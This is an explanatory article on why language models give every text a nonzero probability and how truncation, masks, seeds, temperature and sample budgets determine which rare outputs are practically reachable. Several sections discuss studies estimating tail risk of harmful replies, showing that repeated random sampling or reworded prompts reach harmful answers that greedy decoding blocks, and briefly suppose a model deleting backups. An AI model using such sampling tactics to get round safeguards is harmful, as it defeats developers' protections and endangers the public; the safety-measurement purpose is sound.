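# Nonzero probability versus practical reachability of rare language model outputs

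## How a language model gives every text a probability

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text. Given some starting text, called the prompt, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, picks one, and appends it. It repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the reply. The pick usually involves chance, so one prompt can lead to many different replies.

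A language model has a nonzero chance of writing almost any text, from a shopping list to a working design for a machine nobody has yet thought of, provided the text fits within the length the model can write. The claim that a model "could" produce such a design is therefore nearly always true. It is also true of a program that picks letters at random, which suggests that the claim is not very informative on its own. How informative it is depends on where the probabilities come from and how they add up.

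### From scores to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, tens of thousands or more. At each step it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's score or logit. Scores can be any real numbers, negative ones included, so a further function, the softmax, has to turn them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

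p(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ (sum of exp(score / T) over the whole vocabulary)

T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At three temperatures the formula gives:

| Token | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
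| a | 3 | 99.995% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| b | 2 | 0.005% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| c | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹² % | 3.5% | 12.2% |

A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. At T = 0.1, the probability of token c falls to about one in ten trillion but stays above zero.

The probability of a whole reply follows by multiplication. If x is the prompt and y a reply made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, then

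p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, the product of p(yₜ | earlier tokens) over all positions t. The end marker counts as a token here, so the last factor is the probability that the model stops where it does. This product rule is ordinary probability theory and assumes nothing about neural networks. As Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, point out, it holds for any generative model. It is useful for language models because they compute the factors one after another, and anyone who runs an open model can print them out.

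### Why no text gets a zero

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets a positive probability at every step. The probability of a finite text is the product of these token probabilities, so it is positive too. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of what reinforcement learning adds to a model, makes this argument for finite logits and a softmax that excludes no tokens. Such a softmax assigns "positive probability to every token and hence every finite completion" that the generation rules allow. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) uses control theory to draw a similar conclusion, that a well-trained bot can reach any meaning, "albeit with small probability".

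The set of outputs with probability above zero is the model's support, and a softmax, in the words of Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, "always has full support". They list this as a limitation, because sampling from the unreliable tail spoils the text. Ji and colleagues explain where the property comes from. The softmax is the exact solution to a trade-off between favouring high-scoring tokens and keeping the distribution spread out. As a token's probability shrinks towards zero, the benefit of giving it slightly more grows without limit, so the best distribution never leaves any token with nothing. (Sampling rules that cut off low-ranked tokens, and rounding inside the computer, can put exact zeros back.)

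Engineers once welcomed nonzero probabilities for every text. Older language models counted word sequences in a body of text and gave zero probability to any sequence that did not appear there, so engineers had to correct the zeros with a technique called smoothing. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) notes that the softmax makes smoothing unnecessary.

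Full support, though, guarantees very little probability for any particular text. Mudireddy and colleagues mention 10⁻¹⁰ as an example of a floor below which no token's probability falls. With that floor, a text of 300 tokens has a probability of at least 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. A program that chose each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give every 300-token text a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, which is far higher than that minimum, yet no one would call the program capable of engineering. If a trained model is more likely than this program to write a good design, that must be because of how training changed the scores, not because of the softmax.

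### Measuring improbability in bits

Probabilities as small as 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ are easier to handle as logarithms. The surprisal of an output with probability p is log₂(1/p), measured in bits. An output with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability one in a thousand has about 10 bits, and one with probability one in a million has about 20. Each extra bit halves the probability. In the toy vocabulary at T = 1, tokens a, b and c have surprisals of 0.5, 1.9 and 4.8 bits. Since the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the surprisal of a reply is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

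Now suppose that at every step two tokens are equally likely and the rest have almost no probability. Each token the model picks from the two then adds 1 bit of surprisal, so a particular reply of 300 such tokens has a probability of about 2⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Drawing that reply by chance is practically impossible. Yet almost every 300-token reply the model writes has about this probability, because there are 2³⁰⁰ such replies, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, and their probabilities add up to almost one.

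Every long text has an extremely small probability, even the most banal. The most common mistake is to see such a probability for a particular text and conclude that the model would never write anything like it.

The same thing happens with coin flips, where the numbers are small enough to check. Ahmed and Singh consider 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, with a chance of 0.08%. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads together account for over 53% of the probability. Any particular sequence with 14 heads has a chance of only about one in 200,000, roughly 160 times less than all heads, but there are 38,760 such sequences.

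Information theorists call the large collection of middling sequences the typical set. Mudireddy and colleagues proved a version of this result for language models. In a long reply, the average surprisal per token is almost certainly close to the average entropy of the distributions the model computed for those tokens (the entropy of a distribution is the expected surprisal of a draw from it). The proof holds even if the statistics of the text change from beginning to end. However, the average can differ between replies, so 2³⁰⁰ equally probable replies is a simplification. The estimate that the number of typical texts is nearly 2 to the power of length times entropy also needs care. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) derives it for a well-behaved class of random processes and acknowledges that language models do not strictly belong to that class.

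One bit per token is still a reasonable round figure. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of options a model has at each step, where a factor of 2 corresponds to 1 bit. On exam questions in science and mathematics, six open models had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35, or 0.3 to 0.4 bits. On story writing, one family of models fell from 4.05 (2 bits) to 2.17 (1.1 bits) after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens, up to a tenth of the probability at each step, so the full distributions are somewhat wider than these figures suggest. Even at 0.3 bits per token, a particular 300-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷.

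### Strings and events

People using a language model almost always want a text with a certain property, such as a proof that works or a recipe, and will accept any wording. The relevant probability is therefore that of an event, meaning the set of all texts with that property. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in it.

Even a single text is an event, because more than one token sequence can spell it. If the vocabulary contains "the" as well as "th" and "e", for example, the same three letters can be tokenized in more than one way. Models train on only one of these spellings, but *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) observes that the softmax gives the others positive probability too. The usual practice of scoring only the standard spelling therefore omits some of the text's probability, typically a small share. Scoring only one phrasing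 of a meaning omits much more. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of sentences that some outside test treats as equivalent, and two sentences in the class may share no tokens.

The probability of one exact text can be far lower than the probability of getting any text with the same kind of content. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in a trillion to some prompt contains a working design of the wanted kind, and that the wording of any reply, with or without such a design, adds about 300 bits of surprisal. One in a trillion is about 40 bits, so a particular reply containing a design has a surprisal of about 340 bits, 40 for the design and 300 for the wording. Someone who scored that one text would report a probability near 10⁻¹⁰², although the probability of getting a working design is 10⁻¹².

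Researchers who measure dangerous outputs face this choice. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how likely a model is to explain how to make dangerous substances such as chlorine gas. One of their measures is the probability of a single fixed sentence containing the instructions. It takes only one pass through the model to compute, but they concede that it may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. Another measure is the share of sampled replies that contain useful instructions, which is closer to what they want to know but requires a great many samples.

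The second measure also needs a verifier, a human or automatic test of whether an output has the property. The event is defined only as precisely as this test. Jones and colleagues, for example, checked whether a key word appears anywhere in the reply, so a refusal that mentions the word would pass. Verification is not very difficult for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but it is harder for the design of a machine that nobody has built, because the test may require building it.

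### What "reachable in practice" means

An output is reachable in practice if someone can obtain it with reasonable probability within a stated budget, by a stated method, from a stated starting prompt. The output here is an event, and a claim that it is reachable can be checked only if it specifies the event, budget, method and prompt. The budget is the number of outputs the person can draw and test. The method might be plain sampling at some temperature, or a search that steers the model as it generates. Every probability above depends on the prompt, and a prompt that already contains half the design makes the other half much easier to obtain. The threshold for reasonable probability is a matter of choice, and even odds would do.

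Wu and colleagues give a similar definition. For each question, they add up the probabilities of all correct answers under a stated sampling procedure, and count the question as accessible if the total exceeds a threshold. They need the threshold because many correct answers have positive probability but are "effectively invisible under finite sampling". Soatto and colleagues also separate the set of everything a model can generate from the set it generates with at least some minimum probability. But they apply the minimum to single sentences, and the probability of a single string shrinks as the string gets longer. At 1 bit per token, even a threshold as low as 10⁻⁵⁰ would rule out nearly every 300-token reply that the model writes.

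*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that specifies the event, the prompts, the decoding method and the number of replies. A reply counts as harmful if an automatic judge scores it at 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts are 313 harmful requests, stated plainly with no attempt to get round the model's training. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, always chose the most probable next token, which allows only one reply per request, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling at temperature 1 and 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Neither figure is the model's one true rate, because each depends on the decoding method and the number of replies. Asking only whether harmful replies are possible would not produce a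 rate.

The definition helps people concerned with AI risk sort alarming claims from empty ones. Every unrestricted softmax model with room for the text, even the weakest, could write out an unpublished weapon design, so this possibility doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. A developer who tries a few hundred prompts and sees nothing harmful hasn't learned much either. Jones and colleagues describe a model that behaves well in a small beta test and then reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Angell and colleagues calculate that a service with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each produces one harmful reply a day on average. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ on each query is also formally possible, but at ten billion queries a day it would take an average of 10³⁰ days to appear.

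## When the probability is exactly zero

The softmax never gives a token probability zero, but most deployed systems don't sample directly from it. They cut off unlikely tokens, forbid others, end replies at a set length, and compute with numbers of limited precision. Some of these steps make outputs impossible, while others only make them rarer. If an output's probability is exactly zero, no number of samples will produce it until someone changes the settings or the prompt.

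### Cutting off the tail

Truncation sampling sets the probabilities of low-ranked tokens to zero before each draw and scales up the others so they add up to one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

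Suppose a model had only five tokens to choose from after the words "The soup was":

| Token | Softmax | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.85 | Min-p, fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 50% | 66.7% | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| cold | 25% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 25.8% |
| good | 15% | 0 | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| thin | 7% | 0 | 0 | 7.2% |
| vast | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Thin" is a reasonable word to describe soup, but two of the three rules remove it. Temperature alone removes no words. But if the software first lowers the temperature to 0.5, the probability of "hot" rises to 73%, and top-p and min-p then also keep only "hot" and "cold".

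A text has probability zero if the truncation rule cuts any of its tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used five open models to measure how often truncation would cut the tokens people chose in fiction, encyclopedia articles and news. Top-k with k = 10 cut 18% of them, while top-k with k = 50 and top-p at 0.9 each cut about 8%. If each token independently had an 8% chance of being cut, a 300-token passage would have about a 1 in 70 billion chance of keeping all its tokens. The cuts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but most pages of human prose are probably unreachable word for word at these settings.

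In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) picked 100 less common words, such as "crimson" and "parcels", at random from those ranked between 10,000 and 40,000 by frequency on the web. They found each word in ten passages from books published before 1919, gave a model the 256 tokens before it, and checked whether the sampling rule would keep that word. If the word had several tokens, the rule had to keep every one. The Word Coverage Score is the share of the 1,000 passages in which the rule keeps the word.

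At default or recommended settings, six open models scored between 5.9% and 23%, and between 22% and 57% of the words survived in none of their ten passages. The assistant version of Google's small Gemma-4-E4B model scored lowest, at 5.9%, while its raw version scored 17.3% at the same settings. That gap is unusually large, since assistant training lowered the average score across all matched pairs of models and settings only from 29.0% to 27.7%.

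These scores look far worse than an 8% loss because the test covers only positions where an author chose an uncommon word, while most tokens in a text are easy to predict. The passages are also over a century old, and all the models have fewer than 20 billion parameters. A word that fails in ten passages is still in the model's vocabulary, and a user who asks for a sentence containing "crimson" will almost certainly get one.

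There is also a good reason to truncate. During training, a model's loss on each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so models learn to leave some probability on every word. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one that supplies this extra probability. Truncation is then an attempt to remove the nearly uniform part. The paper illustrates the harm that part can do with an older kind of model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once the model samples a single word that never followed those four in its training text, the next context is also new to it, and its output collapses into gibberish.

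Top-p can cut too much, though, because it may remove a word with a probability of up to 1 − p. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues prefer rules based on a minimum probability. In tests by Garcés Arias and colleagues, a simple minimum of 0.0003 cut less than half as many tokens from human-written text as top-p at 0.9, while keeping about as many candidates on average.

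*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a minimum probability can in principle remove all the bad tokens. If a model never underestimates the log-probability of any token by more than δ, it cannot overestimate the probability of any token by more than 1 − e^−δ, since the probabilities have to sum to one. Discarding every token with a probability up to that level therefore removes all those that could not really occur in that context, along with some good ones. This condition is demanding, since a minimum of 0.0003 requires that the model put no token's probability more than 0.03% below its true value. The theorem helps explain why truncation works, but it doesn't guarantee that text from a real model will be free of bad tokens.

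The effect of truncation on a rare output depends on how the improbability is spread across its tokens. A design that appears in one reply in a trillion has about 40 bits of surprisal. If those bits come from 40 choices between two equally likely tokens, the design can still appear with top-p at 0.9, and rescaling the remaining probabilities may make it more common. If they come from two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million, the same setting almost certainly rules out that text, and the design remains possible only if another wording avoids such tokens.

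### Always taking the top token

Greedy decoding, the most extreme truncation, keeps only the most probable token at each step, so each prompt has one output and every other text has probability zero. Different prompts still lead to different outputs, but there can be tokens that no prompt makes the most probable.

The reason is geometric. Just before the softmax, the network has condensed the text so far into a vector, a list of d numbers, and every token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector of the same length. A token's score is the dot product of the two: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Suppose d is 2 and there are four tokens, with vectors A = (0, 2), B = (2, −1), C = (−2, −1) and D = (0, 0). D is the average of the other three, so its score is always the average of their scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. D therefore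 never ranks first on its own, whatever the prompt. On paper, D lies inside the triangle ABC. In general, a token can never rank first if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. (Some models also add a constant to each token's score, which makes the test more complicated.)

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for such tokens. They found none in the seven language models, which included GPT-2. Thirteen of the 143 translation models, all from one collection, had some, mostly single characters and garbled fragments. A vector is less likely to fall inside the hull when there are more dimensions. For 10,000 tokens with random vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens above 30 dimensions, and real models use hundreds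 or thousands. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo uses about 4,096.

These tokens keep a positive probability under ordinary sampling, so the geometry rules them out only under greedy decoding. A token that passes the test may still never come first, because passing means only that some vector would put it first, and the network may never produce that vector.

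### Masks, length limits and stop rules

A mask sets a token's score to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. *FlashSampling* (2026) describes a sampling method that can handle such scores directly. Developers use masks to ban words or to force a reply into a fixed format. A milder tool is a bias, which adds a finite number to the scores of chosen tokens. Many providers have let their customers set biases. Subtracting 100 from a token's score divides its odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. In exact arithmetic the token's probability stays above zero, though no one will ever see the difference between this and a mask in practice.

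If a developer masks the token for a whole word, the model can still spell the word with smaller tokens or use a synonym. To remove a meaning, a mask would have to block every way of expressing it.

Length limits and stop rules give some outputs a probability of exactly zero. A limit of 2,000 tokens rules out every longer reply, and a rule that ends the reply at a certain phrase rules out every text that continues past that phrase. A user can usually still get the missing text by typing "continue" or asking for the answer in parts.

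Replies would still end without a length limit. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer's internal vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes, so the probability of the end marker never falls below some fixed positive level. Because the model has at least that chance of stopping at every step, it eventually stops with probability one. Greedy decoding can break this guarantee, because a reply in which the end marker never ranks first continues until it reaches a length limit.

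### The floor, and what rounding does to it

The bounded region also gives every other token a minimum probability. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most D, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

p(token) ≥ e^−D ÷ V

because the numerator of the softmax is at least e to the lowest score, and each of the V terms in its denominator is at most e to the highest. With D = 40 and V = 100,000 the floor is about 4 × 10⁻²³. A token at the floor would take about 2 × 10²² draws to appear once. A hundred such tokens in a row have a probability of about 10⁻²²³⁷.

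Low temperatures lower the probability floor. At T = 0.1, the range D grows from 40 to 400 and the floor falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁹. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds such a probability to zero, which is called underflow. In the 16-bit half-precision format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and a score 18 below the top is low enough to cause underflow. Underflow affects only single tokens, because the sampler draws tokens one at a time and never has to compute the probability of the whole text.

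In 32-bit arithmetic, the random numbers used for sampling cause errors at higher probabilities than underflow does. Many samplers add random noise to every score and take the token with the highest total, a method called the Gumbel-max trick. With perfect noise, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. In 32-bit arithmetic the noise cannot exceed roughly 16, so a token whose score trails the leader's by more than this can win only when the leader's noise is unusually low. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical library from Google, 32-bit sampling in the default mode is biased for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁷, which means that their frequencies are wrong but not necessarily zero. Another mode lowers this limit to about 10⁻¹⁴ but takes about twice as much computation.

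*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) reports a case where the capped noise changed whole texts. Masked diffusion models start from blanks and fill them in, often several at a time. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit noise raised the perplexity of their text, a measure of how unpredictable it is to another model, from 31 to 126. Capping the 64-bit noise at the 32-bit maximum brought perplexity back down to 29. According to the same paper, the standard sampling function in PyTorch, which models such as Llama and Mistral use, uses the same trick. However, ordinary language models write one token at a time, and *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) cites a finding that diffusion models have no notable numerical problem when they fill in one token at a time.

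The bias hardly matters for everyday text. But if someone samples billions of replies looking for an output that depends on a single one-in-a-billion token, the bias could make their count wrong.

### One seed, at most 2⁶⁴ outputs

Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, the seed. The same seed, prompt and settings give the same reply, as long as the arithmetic is identical. If one 64-bit seed drives the sampler, a fixed prompt and settings can yield at most 2⁶⁴ distinct outputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the model's entropy averages 1 bit per token, there are about 2³⁰⁰ typical replies of 300 tokens, so nearly all of them are unreachable from any seed.

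The limit is much less severe for events. About 18 million seeds should produce an event with a probability of 10⁻¹². At 10⁻³⁰, the expected number of seeds is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so almost certainly no seed produces the event. The seed therefore reduces the probability of most events with a surprisal well above 64 bits to exactly zero. But nobody sampling at random would notice, because trying every seed would take almost 600 years at a billion replies a second.

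Real services may not be bound by this limit. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned varying probabilities for the same query, which they suggest might come from copies of the model running on different hardware. Each variant would then have its own set of up to 2⁶⁴ outputs. The limit doesn't apply to a service that draws fresh randomness during a reply.

### Why a zero seldom settles a safety question

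Most of these zeros depend on the decoding rule as well as the model, and whoever runs the model can change the rule. For more than 70% of the requests in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, a harmful answer was impossible under greedy decoding but appeared under random sampling. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch to random sampling. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can keep the decoding settings fixed, but it usually can't control the prompt, and rewording the prompt can move a token from below the cut-off to the top of the ranking.

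For an event to have probability zero, every output that counts as the event must have probability zero. If truncation removes one wording of a dangerous recipe but leaves another, the model can still produce the recipe. A mask that allows only the answers "yes" and "no" prevents the model from writing out the recipe in any single reply, but a patient user could still ask about it one detail at a time.

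## How many samples a rare output takes

An output with a probability above zero will eventually appear if someone keeps sampling. If each sample is an independent draw with the same prompt and settings, the expected number of samples needed depends only on that probability.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the probability that one sample has the wanted property. A sample then misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

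P(at least one success in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^−np, so the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successes. If np is far below 1, that chance is roughly np. For example, 1,000 samples have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a one-in-a-million output.

If each independent sample produces the output with probability p, the average number of samples until it first appears, W, is 1/p. The first draw uses one sample, and with probability 1 − p it misses and the wait starts again, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W. A one-in-a-million output therefore takes a million samples on average, but a million samples have only a 63% chance of producing it. When p is small, the chance that n samples all miss is about e^(−np), which is about 0.37 when np = 1. It falls to 0.05 when np is about 3, so a 95% chance of seeing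 the output takes about 3/p samples. A 50% chance takes about 0.7/p samples, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p.

An output with a surprisal of s bits takes 2ˢ samples on average. That many samples gives about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and a 95% chance takes about three times as many, or 1.6 more bits. The choice between 63% and 95% matters much less than an error in s, because an error of ten bits changes the number of samples about a thousandfold.

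### What different budgets buy

Ten thousand samples per prompt is a lot for a laboratory test. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew that many for each problem, and Angell and colleagues did the same for each harmful request.

A popular chatbot produces far more. People sent ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*. If the number of messages per user stayed the same, that would be about 4.3 billion messages a day. The true number may be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that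 users send 50% more messages a day six months after they sign up.

As an extreme case, suppose an organisation draws a billion samples a day for thirty years, about 1.1 × 10¹³ in total. The table gives the chance of at least one success for each number of samples.

| Surprisal of the event | Samples for a 95% chance | Laboratory test (10⁴) | One day of chatbot traffic (4.3 × 10⁹) | Thirty years at a billion a day (1.1 × 10¹³) |
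|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 3,100 | 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 20 bits | 3.1 million | 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 30 bits | 3.2 billion | 1 in 110,000 | 98% | almost 100% |
| 40 bits | 3.3 trillion | 1 in 110 million | 0.4% | 99.995% |
| 50 bits | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 260,000 | 1% |
| 100 bits | 3.8 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²⁶ | 1 in 3 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

These surprisals are for events, not particular texts. For the chatbot, p is the event's average probability over all the requests people make, most of which have nothing to do with the event. A reply with a probability of one in a thousand on some unusual request is therefore much rarer across all traffic.

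The thirty-year budget is a billion times the laboratory budget, yet it extends the reach by only 30 bits, from about 13 to about 43. Each tenfold increase in spending adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so going from 43 bits to 100 would take 17 more tenfold increases. At a thousandth of a cent per sample, 10³⁰ samples would cost 10²⁵ dollars, about a hundred billion times what the world economy produces in a year. If the price of a sample halved every year, the same spending would gain one bit a year and take 57 years to reach 100 bits. Plain sampling can't reach an event at 100 bits on any realistic budget; that would take a different prompt, model or method.

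### Outputs that need many correct steps

Surprisals of this size are easy to reach when an output has many parts and all of them have to be right. Suppose a design takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, given that the steps before it are right. The whole design then has a probability of 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, and a day of chatbot-scale sampling would produce thousands of them. If the model gets each step right only 10% of the time, the probability is 10⁻²⁰, or 66 bits, and a billion samples a day would take about 270 million years to produce one. Each additional step at 10% costs 3.3 bits, which is as much as a tenfold increase in the budget buys. (In practice a model that gets one step right is often more likely to get the next one right too, so people who multiply average success rates can badly underestimate the total.)

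If someone can check each step as soon as the model writes it, they can retry that step until it is right. When each step has a 10% chance of being right, it takes ten tries on average, so 20 steps take about 200 tries instead of 10²⁰, because a failure at step 15 does not undo the 14 steps before it. This requires a test that works on unfinished designs, which may be harder to build than a test for finished ones. The test also has to reject steps that are correct in themselves but can't lead to a working design. Otherwise the search will have to return to earlier steps, which takes more tries.

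### Finding the good output among the others

The formula for at least one success gives the chance that a set of samples contains a good output. Someone who wants to use that output also has to find it. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge a reply, judging a million replies takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years.

An automatic verifier is faster, but its errors matter more as good replies get rarer. Suppose one reply in a million is good, and the verifier accepts every good reply but also one bad reply in a thousand. In three million samples, it will accept about three good replies and about 3,000 bad ones. Drawing more samples won't improve that ratio. For half of the accepted replies to be good, the verifier can wrongly accept bad replies at a rate no higher than about p, the probability of a good reply, which here is one in a million.

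Wrong rejections do much less harm. A verifier that rejects half of the good replies at random only doubles the number of samples needed, which adds one bit. Brown and colleagues found such errors in CodeContests, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Of 122 problems that came with Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. One cause is that some problems allow several valid outputs but their tests accept only one. A model can still pass these tests if it happens to produce the accepted output.

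Sampling a correct answer was much easier than identifying it in experiments with MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer within 100 samples for 82.9% of the problems, and within 10,000 samples for 98.4%. The researchers then tried to choose a final answer without looking at the answer key. They took the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a second network trained to score replies), or a combination of the two. The method that gained most from the extra samples chose correctly for 40.5% of the problems with 100 samples and only 41.4% with 10,000. Voting cannot select a rare correct answer because it picks the most common one, and the reward model, which could have selected it, was not accurate enough.

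*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) shows that a reward model's accuracy can predict how much extra samples will help. In the study, a language model writes up to 30 drafts to suit a particular user, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A formula based on the reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of the chosen drafts with an average error of 2.9% across 15 combinations of task and reward model. In two of the combinations, the scores were almost unrelated to actual quality, and drawing more drafts brought almost no improvement.

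Two rare outputs with the same probability p can carry very different levels of risk, because some cause harm only if someone recognises them. If a model running a company's computers outputs a command that deletes the backups, the damage happens whether or not anyone was looking for that output. But a person seeking a weapon design has to recognise the working version among plausible ones that fail.

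### Raising the temperature

Sampling at a higher temperature is the simplest way to make unusual outputs more common. At temperature T, a token with probability pᵢ at T = 1 gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over the whole vocabulary)

This is equivalent to the softmax formula, because dividing all the scores by T raises the unnormalised probabilities to the power 1/T. If one token is 10,000 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is only 100 times as likely at T = 2. At a temperature of zero, which is greedy decoding in effect, every sample is the same, so drawing 10,000 is no more useful than drawing one. Brown and colleagues used a positive temperature as their only source of variety.

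The formula depends only on a token's probability, so it raises unlikely good tokens and unlikely bad ones alike. There are usually many more bad ones. Suppose that at some step the ordinary continuation has a probability of 98.9%, an original and useful one has 0.1%, and 1,000 junk tokens have 0.001% each, or 1% together:

| | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 98.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 23.7% |
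| Original, useful token | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| All junk tokens | 1% | 6.4% | 31.6% | 75.5% |

Raising T from 1 to 1.2 triples the chance of the useful token but multiplies the chance of junk by more than six, and the risk of junk compounds over a long text. If a design needs the useful token at one position and no junk at the other 299, its probability is about one in 20,000 at T = 1 and about one in 135 billion at T = 1.2. It drops this far because the chance of avoiding junk 299 times in a row falls from 5% to one in 400 million. Real models can often recover from an odd word, so the actual drop is likely to be smaller.

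Raising the temperature works better when the output is short, when many of its steps call for an unusual choice, or when a verifier can discard the junk early. Truncation can also remove junk, but it also selects tokens by probability. In this example, any threshold between the junk's 0.001% and the useful token's 0.1% would work, but whoever sets it has to know that the useful token is above it. If the idea were more original, the useful token might also be at 0.001%, and neither temperature nor truncation could separate it from the junk.

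### What 10,000 attempts achieved

Brown and colleagues named their paper after the infinite monkey theorem, according to which a monkey typing at random forever will almost surely type any given text. A model that gives every possible output a nonzero probability would likewise solve every problem with unlimited samples, so they asked how many problems a model could solve with a feasible number.

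They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They drew N answers per problem, with N at least k, and calculated how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one. This gives a less noisy estimate than drawing k answers once.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
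| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repair | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| All Pythia models, programming contests | 0 | 0 (10,000) |

The software repairs came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published programs. The best system at the time solved 43% of them with one attempt per fault, and the DeepSeek model overtook it by sampling more. Sampling more could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per fault with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

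The result for Pythia-160M needs some caution because the model has only 160 million parameters and MATH is graded only on the final answer, which a model can guess. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems from the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found it valid in more than 90% of them, but they did no such check for Pythia. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. The researchers suspect the models failed because they were trained on less code.

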